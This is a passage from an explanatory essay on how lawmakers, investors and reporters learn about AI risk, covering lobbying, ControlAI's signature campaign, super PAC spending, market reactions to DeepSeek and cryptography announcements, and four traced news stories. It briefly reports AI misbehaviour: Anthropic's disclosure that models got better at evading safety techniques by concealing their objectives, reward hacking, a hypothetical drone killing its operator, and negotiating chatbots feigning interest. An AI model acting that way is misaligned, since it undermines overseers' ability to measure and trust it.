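The American evidence is more anecdotal. García Martínez quotes an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver and visited congressional offices in 2024 and 2025. People in at least five offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. One member of the House of Representatives did not know that people can't readily interpret how a language model works. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

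Mass_Driver told these stories to argue that AI safety groups should hire more advocates, and had little reason to mention an office that already knew about whistleblower law. So we can't tell from these examples how common such gaps in knowledge are.

Some members of Congress know a great deal about AI. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Don Beyer, a 73-year-old representative from Virginia, had enrolled in a master's degree in machine learning. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whose colleagues bring him their questions, already had a master's in artificial intelligence. Interest has also grown. In 2018 a typical meeting of the House AI caucus drew about 20 of the chamber's 435 members, Gulf News reported, but by 2023 lawmakers were crowding into briefings. At one briefing, some asked good questions about how AI learns and where it gets its data.

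Lawmakers who are interested in AI still have limited time to study it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills that legislators in 48 states introduced in roughly the first half of 2026, an average of 28 per state. Most state bills die without a vote, so few legislators have to study all 28, but somebody has to decide which ones deserve attention. In Congress, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a nearly 270-page draft law on the most advanced models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that congressional staff come to him with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

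Anna Lenhart, who worked on technology policy for Trahan, told Gulf News that Congress's job is to understand how technology affects society, and that it does not have to know the "nuts and bolts" of every technology it regulates. Obernolte similarly says that legislators regularly vote on complicated medical and financial subjects, and that the rules of Medicaid are no simpler than computers.

A senator doesn't need to know how to train a model, but several of the gaps that advocates found would matter even by Lenhart's standard. For example, a legislator who wrongly believes the law protects employees who report dangers will not see any need to fix it.

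### Who does the explaining

Busy legislators learn from whoever comes to see them, and companies can afford to send many people. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists at four companies in 2024: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. Much of this lobbying had little to do with AI safety, because large technology companies also lobby about taxes, competition and privacy.

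lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* uses official disclosures to count at least 530 AI-related meetings with British ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, people from industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind laboratory alone had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The figures cover only ministers, because MPs do not have to disclose their meetings.

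A company can influence legislators without lying to them. In 2023 Sam Altman entertained members of Congress at a private dinner by having ChatGPT write a speech for them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, taught legislators about the layers of computing behind such a model and presented his own plan for regulating AI. A lesson like this can be accurate and still leave out the tests that went badly, and somebody new to the subject would have no way to notice the omission.

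Academics don't always give lawmakers a source of advice separate from AI companies. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke at an AI briefing for House members in April 2023. By June he was on leave and working at OpenAI.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that companies should set the boundaries because nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute called this "a convenient narrative" for the companies that would benefit. Her objection is fair, because the same argument would let banks write banking law. But Schmidt was right that much of the expertise is inside the companies. Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s and now relies partly on fellowships that place outside technologists in congressional offices.

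Industry lobbying doesn't always push against regulation. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September 2026 that President Trump was resisting calls by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for more oversight.

Campaigners also supply some of what lawmakers know about AI. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes how PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety for December 2025. It wrote a memo that went to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. An MP could therefore have read PauseAI's case in the memo and heard it again in a colleague's speech without realising that PauseAI had drafted both. Legislators borrow words from outside groups on every subject, but on most others they have some knowledge of their own to check them against.

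### A statement nobody would sign

When ControlAI showed its campaign statement to some MPs and staffers, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers it had briefed had signed the statement. The number of supporters passed 100 around the end of the year, and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists a former minister for AI among them.

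The advisers were wrong, and the statement's wording helps to explain why. It begins with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A signatory can agree with that part without making a prediction, and an MP mocked by a reporter for believing in killer robots can point to the Nobel laureates. Signatories also warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

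García Martínez uses the same method in meetings. A parliamentarian who hears a campaigner say that AI could cause extinction asks how, but one who is handed a list of people who have said so reads it and sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is on it. The list makes the idea respectable before anyone has explained it. Like Goldman's novice, though, the parliamentarian is counting experts without knowing how many reached their view independently.

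Speaking out is riskier for politicians who know less about the subject. Those who support a campaign have to explain why in their own words, and García Martínez found that they were reluctant to speak if they couldn't easily remember the argument. They also need something to propose. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

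### Ten signatures

Even a politician who understands AI extinction risk may not want to be the first to sign a statement about it. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator in the world, US Representative Ted Lieu, had done so before ControlAI's campaign began.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how people join riots, strikes and other activities that feel safer in company. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they do. Herding is one reason a person's threshold might be above zero.

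Suppose ten MPs are considering a statement. One will sign alone, one needs to see one other signature, one needs two, and so on up to an MP who needs nine. The first signature brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all ten sign. At each step,

number of signatures next = number of MPs whose threshold is no higher than the number of signatures now

and the process stops when the number no longer changes.

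Now suppose the MP who needed only one other signature is ill and never sees the statement. The first MP still signs, but everyone else needs at least two signatures and sees only one, so nobody else signs. The campaign ends with one supporter instead of ten, although none of the remaining MPs has changed their mind about AI.

| Signatures the absent MP needed to see first | MPs who sign |
|---|---|
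| Nobody is absent | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 |

If one MP is missing, the campaign loses more signatures the earlier that MP would have signed. A reporter who saw only one name on the list might describe that MP as a lone eccentric, even though eight colleagues would have signed if enough others had done so first. It would be equally wrong to treat ten names as proof that ten MPs are firmly convinced, since the last one signed only after everyone else had.

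This example is unusually fragile because only one MP has each threshold. If there were twenty MPs, two at each level, and one dropped out, the other nineteen would still sign. The model also gives every signature equal weight, whereas in politics some signatures have as much influence as many others combined. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. lgonza attributes much of its early momentum to Boris Johnson, who signed within ten days of the launch.

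### Whether the model fits the campaign

ControlAI's experience looks a lot like Granovetter's model. García Martínez writes that the first few supporters were the hardest to get, because they saw more risk in taking a position. After about ten, the number grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 to 50, support came more easily.

But García Martínez gives several reasons for the change: MPs felt safer once trusted colleagues had signed, existing supporters introduced ControlAI to other members, and more constituents wrote in. Introductions lead to more meetings, so they could speed up a campaign even if nobody cared who else had signed.

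These explanations predict different results. If introductions were the only explanation, ControlAI would have held more meetings but persuaded about the same share of the people it met. If signatures made other people readier to sign, that share should have risen. It rose from about one in three by May 2025 to about one in two, according to *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026). If the later figure covers the whole campaign, roughly six in ten of those briefed after May 2025 must have signed, unless some people who had first declined signed later. Granovetter's model would also predict these later signatures, since an MP unwilling to be the tenth to sign might be willing to be the sixtieth.

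This is some evidence for the model, but other things changed too. ControlAI kept improving its pitch, and AI models got better. García Martínez notes that sexualised deepfakes also made the harm from AI harder for politicians to ignore. Members introduced by a friend were also probably more sympathetic from the start.

The published totals show that signing slowed after about December 2025. By mid-May 2025, one in three of just over 70 lawmakers had signed, or about 25. The campaign passed 100 signatures around December, a rate of about 11 a month, and lgonza reports 125 on 5 May 2026, or about five a month after that. The lawmakers who still hadn't signed may have had high thresholds for signing, or ControlAI may have shifted from collecting names to seeking a ban. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but was referring to speeches and parliamentary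 debates as well as signatures.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds its recruitment among the fastest. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, roughly half ControlAI's rate. But Zero Hour asks its supporters to back a specific bill, and ControlAI's statement asks only for regulation in general, so the comparison may flatter ControlAI.

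Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that by September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on building superintelligence in Britain. Serving ministers would have risked much more by signing, because they have to defend government policy in public and the government opposed the ban.

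Fear of voters doesn't seem to explain much of the reluctance in Britain. Members of the House of Lords never face an election, so if that fear were the main obstacle, they should have signed far more readily than MPs. They made up 35 per cent of García Martínez's sample and about 37 per cent of the signatures in May 2026, while MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample and about 37 per cent of the signatures. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and some people signed without a briefing.

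### Campaign money

American politicians face a more direct threat. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light regulation, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The network's donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its stated mission, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), is to oppose policies that stifle innovation "and those who support that agenda".

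*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raised a huge fund, then used it to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts", presumably to warn the remaining senators.

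Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law called the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in the Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total a little lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

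A legislator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill could take that race as a warning or a reassurance. Bores wrote such a bill, attracted millions of dollars in hostile spending, and lost. On the other hand, his allies spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, and the voters chose another candidate who wanted AI safety. A less famous legislator couldn't count on $15 million in support, though. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, which is a fair reading of a primary with many other issues.

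The November elections made the threat look weaker. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

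White argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that crypto super PACs get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that this dominance has now shrunk. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. According to White, Fairshake could still advertise a success rate of about 92 per cent because it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but it won only 10 of 18 competitive races. A politician who looked only at the overall rate would therefore be more afraid of Fairshake than its record justifies.

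Election results are a poor measure of how much legislators fear super PAC spending, however. If the threat of it leads a legislator to quietly drop a bill, no super PAC needs to spend money in that legislator's district. Even legislators who expect to win may not want to spend a year raising money to answer attack ads. Paul Jorgensen, a political scientist who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the industry's money "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". He may be right, but showing it would require comparing the votes of similar members who did and did not expect to be targeted.

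A politician who supports AI regulation may attract millions of dollars from Public First, which gives voters one more reason to wonder whether a warning about the danger is sincere. Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it goes to elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's network.

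Some American politicians now speak openly anyway. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Several AI company employees endorsed it, including researchers who gave their names, which left other politicians a little less isolated if they spoke out.

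### Agreement and understanding

A politician who signs a statement agrees with it, or at least sees no harm in it, but may not be able to explain why a model might deceive its testers. García Martínez regards a public position as a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. It is better evidence that they care than that they understand. Politicians are polite to visitors, as García Martínez points out, so a signature means more than praise for a helpful meeting. Still, a politician could sign after a 45-minute meeting because the Nobel laureates impressed them, and soon forget the argument.

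Politicians who decline to sign may not understand the issue either. Someone who refuses because ChatGPT gives bad recipes hasn't understood it, and neither has someone who repeats an AI company's talking points.

Politicians' actions after signing are better evidence of what they understand. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had supported ControlAI's campaign, proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI helped draft it, so the text alone is weak evidence of how much they understood. But an MP who defends such a power in debate has to explain what would count as an emergency and how the government would know one had begun. A minister can also ask follow-up questions, which the MP has to answer without a campaigner's draft.

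## How investors read news about AI safety

Investors can influence the debate about AI by selling. When enough of them sell on the same day, the fall in price becomes news, and reporters often explain it as investors' judgment of the latest AI story. Investors' remarks also make news, as when the investor Chamath Palihapitiya claimed in November 2026 that AI could break Bitcoin. *Claude AI Responds to Chamath Palihapitiya's Claim That AI Could Break Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chatbot rated the claim partly right.

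Most people who manage money aren't AI specialists either. They have to judge whether a technical claim is true, whether it will change a company's profits, and how far the share price already reflects it. They can also make money while being wrong about the technology, because prices depend partly on what other people believe. A trader who thinks a damaging rumour is false, but expects others to believe it, can sell shares now and buy them back later at a lower price.

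### Nvidia and the $5.6 million model

On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, fell 17 per cent. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss by any American company. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a language model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests. Commentators repeated that it had cost less than $6 million to train. Many investors reasoned that if this was true, American companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

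The number came from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), about the earlier model that the company turned into R1. DeepSeek had counted the hours its chips ran and multiplied them by an assumed rental price:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek explained that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The extra training that produced R1 cost $294,000, by DeepSeek's later account, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on hardware over its history. The $5.6 million was the cost of a single training run, so it was not comparable with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

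Comparing one training run with another would have been fairer. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with how fast costs were already falling. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip sales to China, but his figure still suggests that DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, rather than hundreds of times.

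Cheaper AI does not necessarily mean fewer chips. If AI became ten times cheaper to run and people used it twenty times as much, spending on it would double. Nvidia's shares regained more than two-fifths of their January loss the day after the crash, and the company's value passed $5 trillion that October. The people who sold in January could not have known this, and it was reasonable to worry about a cheap, capable rival. But DeepSeek had published its cost figure in late December, a month before the crash, so investors became alarmed well after the technical news came out.

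A few days later, researchers at Cisco reported that R1 had failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts they tried. This safety finding gave investors no obvious reason to sell Nvidia shares.

### Bitcoin and the unnamed algorithms

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with digital signatures, which are secure only while a problem in elliptic-curve mathematics remains too hard to solve. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said these did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, also issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately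 reconcile the two statements.

Neither notice named an algorithm, but other people soon suggested which ones might be affected. That night Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that the news was "a big deal" and that he couldn't share all the details. When asked what was affected, he told people to assume that it included anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common cryptographic method. Someone asked whether RSA-2048, a widely used version, had been cracked, and Prince replied, "There are things worse than that." He later deleted the reply. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) and *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the fall in cryptocurrency prices.

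| Time in the eastern US | Event | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Peak before the official warnings | $61,243 |
| Night of 2 December | Shortly after Prince's posts | about $59,300 |
| Morning of 3 December | Low point after the posts | about $50,900 |
| Early on 5 December | Before the AI companies' statement | $43,303 |
| Later on 5 December | Brief high after the statement | about $44,700 |

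When Prince posted, the official warnings were already public and bitcoin was only about 3 per cent below its peak. It then fell 14 per cent overnight. Prince's post may not have caused the whole fall, because traders were still taking in the warnings, and coins had moved out of four bitcoin wallets that nobody had touched since about 2010.

On 3 December the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the findings had not broken RSA-2048. This was good news for online banking, but Bitcoin doesn't use RSA. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) explained the difference, then said in its summary that there was no immediate threat because no public evidence showed that the findings could expose Bitcoin's private keys. That doesn't follow, because the companies were deliberately keeping the evidence private and investors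 could infer very little from not seeing it.

Specialists were also guessing. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, thought the NSA's advice implied that common 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." Bitcoin also uses a 256-bit curve, though not one that Valsorda named. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi argued against inferring a breakthrough from old policy, since the NSA had dropped one of the curves from its approved list years before.

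The companies did not comment until 5 December, after most of the fall. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that these were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green had pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, but that subtler results often need a human expert to check them. Investors and independent experts had neither code nor a paper with which to check the companies' claims.

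It is tempting to treat the price as a measure of the danger anyway. Between the peak and the morning of 5 December, bitcoin fell about 29 per cent. If investors had thought there was a 29 per cent chance of bitcoin becoming worthless, and otherwise valued it as before, the price would have been

$61,243 × (1 − 0.29) ≈ $43,500

which is very close to the real one. But the price would have been the same if everyone had been certain that Bitcoin would survive and that an awkward upgrade would take 29 per cent off its value.

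Some of the selling also had little to do with anyone's beliefs. Suppose a trader puts in $10,000, borrows $40,000 and buys $50,000 of bitcoin. A 20 per cent fall wipes out the trader's own money, so the lender sells the coins to recover the loan. That pushes the price down further and forces the next borrower to sell. Berkowitz reports that more than 500,000 traders had faced such forced sales by early Saturday. Late on Friday, bitcoin fell about 10 per cent in 30 minutes, which looks more like forced selling than investors reassessing the security of bitcoin's elliptic-curve cryptography.

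Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, worries that people will be slower to believe the next warning, which may be as serious as it sounds. That is a real danger, but the officials and companies had not raised a false alarm. The weaknesses exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. The officials and companies also had a good reason for secrecy, since naming the weak algorithm could help attackers. But because of that secrecy, Prince's posts were the most specific information many investors had for several days.

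On 30 November, *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (Constantin, 2026) reported experts' view that new work by Anthropic was theoretical and would not threaten today's encryption. This was correct, but the work was separate from the discoveries announced two days later. An investor who remembered only that Anthropic's cryptography result was theoretical would have been thinking of the wrong result.

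### Anthropic's warning to shareholders

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus that lists the risks to its business. In September, Semafor's business writers, who admitted that they "aren't tech experts", imagined such a list for an AI company in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). One entry was "We do not know how our products work. Don't ask us."

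Anthropic's real prospectus became public on 26 October. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, and one warning is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

Under US law, people who buy Anthropic's shares can sue if the filing contains a false statement about something important or omits something it should have included. This discourages a company from hiding a danger, but gives it no reason to leave out a remote one. The State of AI, a news site, is therefore only partly right to argue that this apparent confession deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings because the company made it under legal liability.

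Suppose a harm has one chance in 10,000 of happening and would lead to $10 billion in claims if the company had failed to mention it. The expected cost of leaving it out is

$10,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = $1,000,000

A lawyer can write a paragraph warning of a risk in a few hours, so a company will include one. The paragraph would be much the same if the risk had a different probability, such as one in ten. US rules require companies to describe important risks but not to estimate their probability, and a reader can't work it out from the word "could". Regulators don't check the list of risks for accuracy. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not passed judgment on it.

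Nolan notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. That is only one person's guess, but it gives investors a clearer idea of what he believes than statements about what AI "could" do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction risk seriously, reads the filing closely and complains that the company plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. So the same filing can look shockingly frank to a business reporter and evasive to someone who follows AI safety.

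Investors learn more from what a company admits has already happened than from its warnings about what could happen. Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. This difference also matters in court. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned that security problems might occur but had not revealed that it had already found one.

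On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. It said it had based this judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

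Both accounts can be true, because progress on well-specified tasks is only part of a company's overall progress. But an investor who read only the amended filing might think there was nothing to observe yet. An investor who also read METR's assessment would know its conclusion but could not check most of the best evidence for it. Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), so investors had two weeks to read METR's assessment and nine days to read the amended filing.

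Many investors may have read the threshold as good news. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company thinks it must achieve this to keep up with its rivals. A shareholder could see a company pulling ahead, while a safety researcher would worry about people losing control of the process. OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous.

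Financial analysts were mostly not looking for information about safety. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required it to keep 40 to 50 per cent of its revenue after the direct costs of providing its services. If it kept less than 35 per cent, its fair value would be at least 70 per cent lower. An analyst who believes this has good reason to read the accounts before the pages on misalignment.

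### Companies that exaggerate their AI

Investors also have to watch for AI washing, in which a company exaggerates its use of AI to attract money or customers. The SEC announced its first cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, but it did not have the abilities it advertised. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

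Later cases involved operating businesses. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about software for taking drive-through orders, because people had to step in for most of them. That April, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that workers in the Philippines were secretly completing purchases that investors thought the AI was making.

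An investigator can settle a claim that AI takes a company's orders by finding out whether people took them instead. Proving that a company has exaggerated how safe its model is is much harder, because even honest specialists disagree about what the tests show. The SEC's cases therefore protect investors much better from false claims about using AI than from exaggerated claims about its safety.

### People paid to own AI shares

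Fund managers' clients usually compare them with a market index. Suppose AI companies make up 30 per cent of the index, and a manager who is worried about them holds only 15 per cent. If AI shares rise by 40 per cent and everything else stays flat, the index gains 12 per cent and the fund gains 6, and the manager has to explain to clients why they missed half the gains. A manager who copies the index avoids this, so fund managers have the same reason to herd as columnists do. A large holding in AI companies is therefore weak evidence that the manager thinks the technology is safe.

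Analysts at banks have a different conflict of interest, because their employer may be helping to sell the shares they write about. Goldman Sachs, for example, is one of the banks named on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had sold them did worse than shares recommended by analysts elsewhere. Regulators have since separated analysts more strictly from the bankers who sell shares, so the problem may be smaller now.

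Pessimists can have money at stake too. Burry, who accuses AI companies of hyping panic, had disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir in 2025. Reporters should ask what any investor they quote owns or has bet against.

Analysts' forecasts can also just follow the price. During the December crash, Standard Chartered cut its year-end forecast for bitcoin from $100,000 to $60,000, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported. The new forecast was still about a third above the market price, with less than four weeks of the year left. The bank's analyst also gave a more useful estimate, that about 2 million bitcoins sat in wallets whose public keys were exposed. Those coins would be at risk if someone learned to work out private keys from public ones, but nobody had publicly shown that AI could do this.

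There is still little evidence of how much fund managers and analysts know about AI. Surveys usually cover their views on prices. In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, for instance, 54 per cent said that AI shares were in a bubble, but someone can hold that view without knowing what a training run is. Trading records can't show what investors understand either. One investor may have sold Nvidia in January 2025 after misunderstanding DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, while another may have understood it and sold because they expected everyone else to get it wrong.

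## Four stories traced from source to headline

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misled people only when others repeated it without DeepSeek's explanation. Four other stories, from 2017 to 2026, can also be traced from the first document to the headline. In two, the press made AI sound more dangerous than the evidence showed, and in a third it made AI sound less capable. The most recent story led to errors in both directions.

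### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In June 2017 Lewis, Yarats and colleagues published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory about software that bargains. Two chatbots had to agree, by typed conversation, how to divide a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each chatbot. The researchers trained them on several thousand negotiations between people, then ran practice rounds that rewarded good deals.

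When both chatbots kept learning during practice, their messages drifted from English because the reward depended on the deal, not on grammar. One message included the words "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers gave this problem a single sentence in their paper. They wanted software that could bargain with people, so they let one chatbot learn and kept the other fixed.

The paper reported "divergence from human language", and Facebook's blog post went slightly further, adding that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The Atlantic soon ran a headline about a non-human language. In mid-July Fast Company printed some of the garbled messages and asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages, though it also reported that Facebook had simply chosen to require English. By 31 July the Independent's headline described Facebook's robots as "shut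 down after they start talking to each other in their own language".

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called such coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. Gizmodo and the BBC published sceptical accounts within about a day.

The main cause was lack of knowledge. Researchers stop training runs and change their settings all the time, so anyone who knew this would have seen nothing alarming in this one. The timing probably contributed too, because Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had quarrelled publicly the week before about whether AI was dangerous. The blog post's extra words also gave reporters some excuse.

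The chatbots sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could concede it later. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and it was a more interesting result than the one the late-July headlines reported.

### The drone that killed its operator, 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society published a summary under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. The summary quoted Hamilton as saying that "we" had trained a drone in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missiles, subject to a human operator's final approval. In this account, the drone earned points for destroying missiles, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After it was trained not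 to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

The summary attracted little attention for several days. On 1 June Vice published a story headlined "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", and other outlets followed. An Air Force spokesperson told Insider that the service had run no such simulation. The next day the society added a statement in which Hamilton admitted misspeaking. The scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and Hamilton said of the Air Force, "We've never run that experiment". Vice changed its headline.

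Reporters deserve less blame for this error than for the one about Facebook. The mistake came from their source, a named officer in charge of this subject whom a respected professional body had quoted at length. Haste made it worse, because an outlet that waited a day for the Air Force's answer would have published a different story.

A reporter with technical knowledge might also have doubted the story. A simulated drone can kill its operator only if programmers have put an operator into the simulation, made it possible to attack that operator, and let the drone keep scoring points afterwards. That is a lot of extra work for a test of spotting missiles. A reporter who realised this would have asked who built the simulation and whether anyone had written up the results.

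The correction could mislead people too, because the behaviour that the imaginary test illustrated is real. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a boat-racing program that circled to collect the same targets and never finished the race. A reader who concluded from the Air Force's denial that AI systems don't do such things would have been wrong, as later events showed.

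### The disappointing launch of GPT-5, 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. The launch went badly, and reporters were right to cover its problems. Altman admitted that a fault in the software that chose between versions of the model made it seem "way dumber" on the first day. Some bars in the presentation's charts were the wrong height, and many users protested when OpenAI removed an older model they liked.

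Some commentators then judged the whole field by one disappointing product. Five days after the launch, The New Yorker published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport. *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In early September the New York Times ran an essay by Gary Marcus, with a headline describing imminent superintelligence as a fever dream that was finally breaking.

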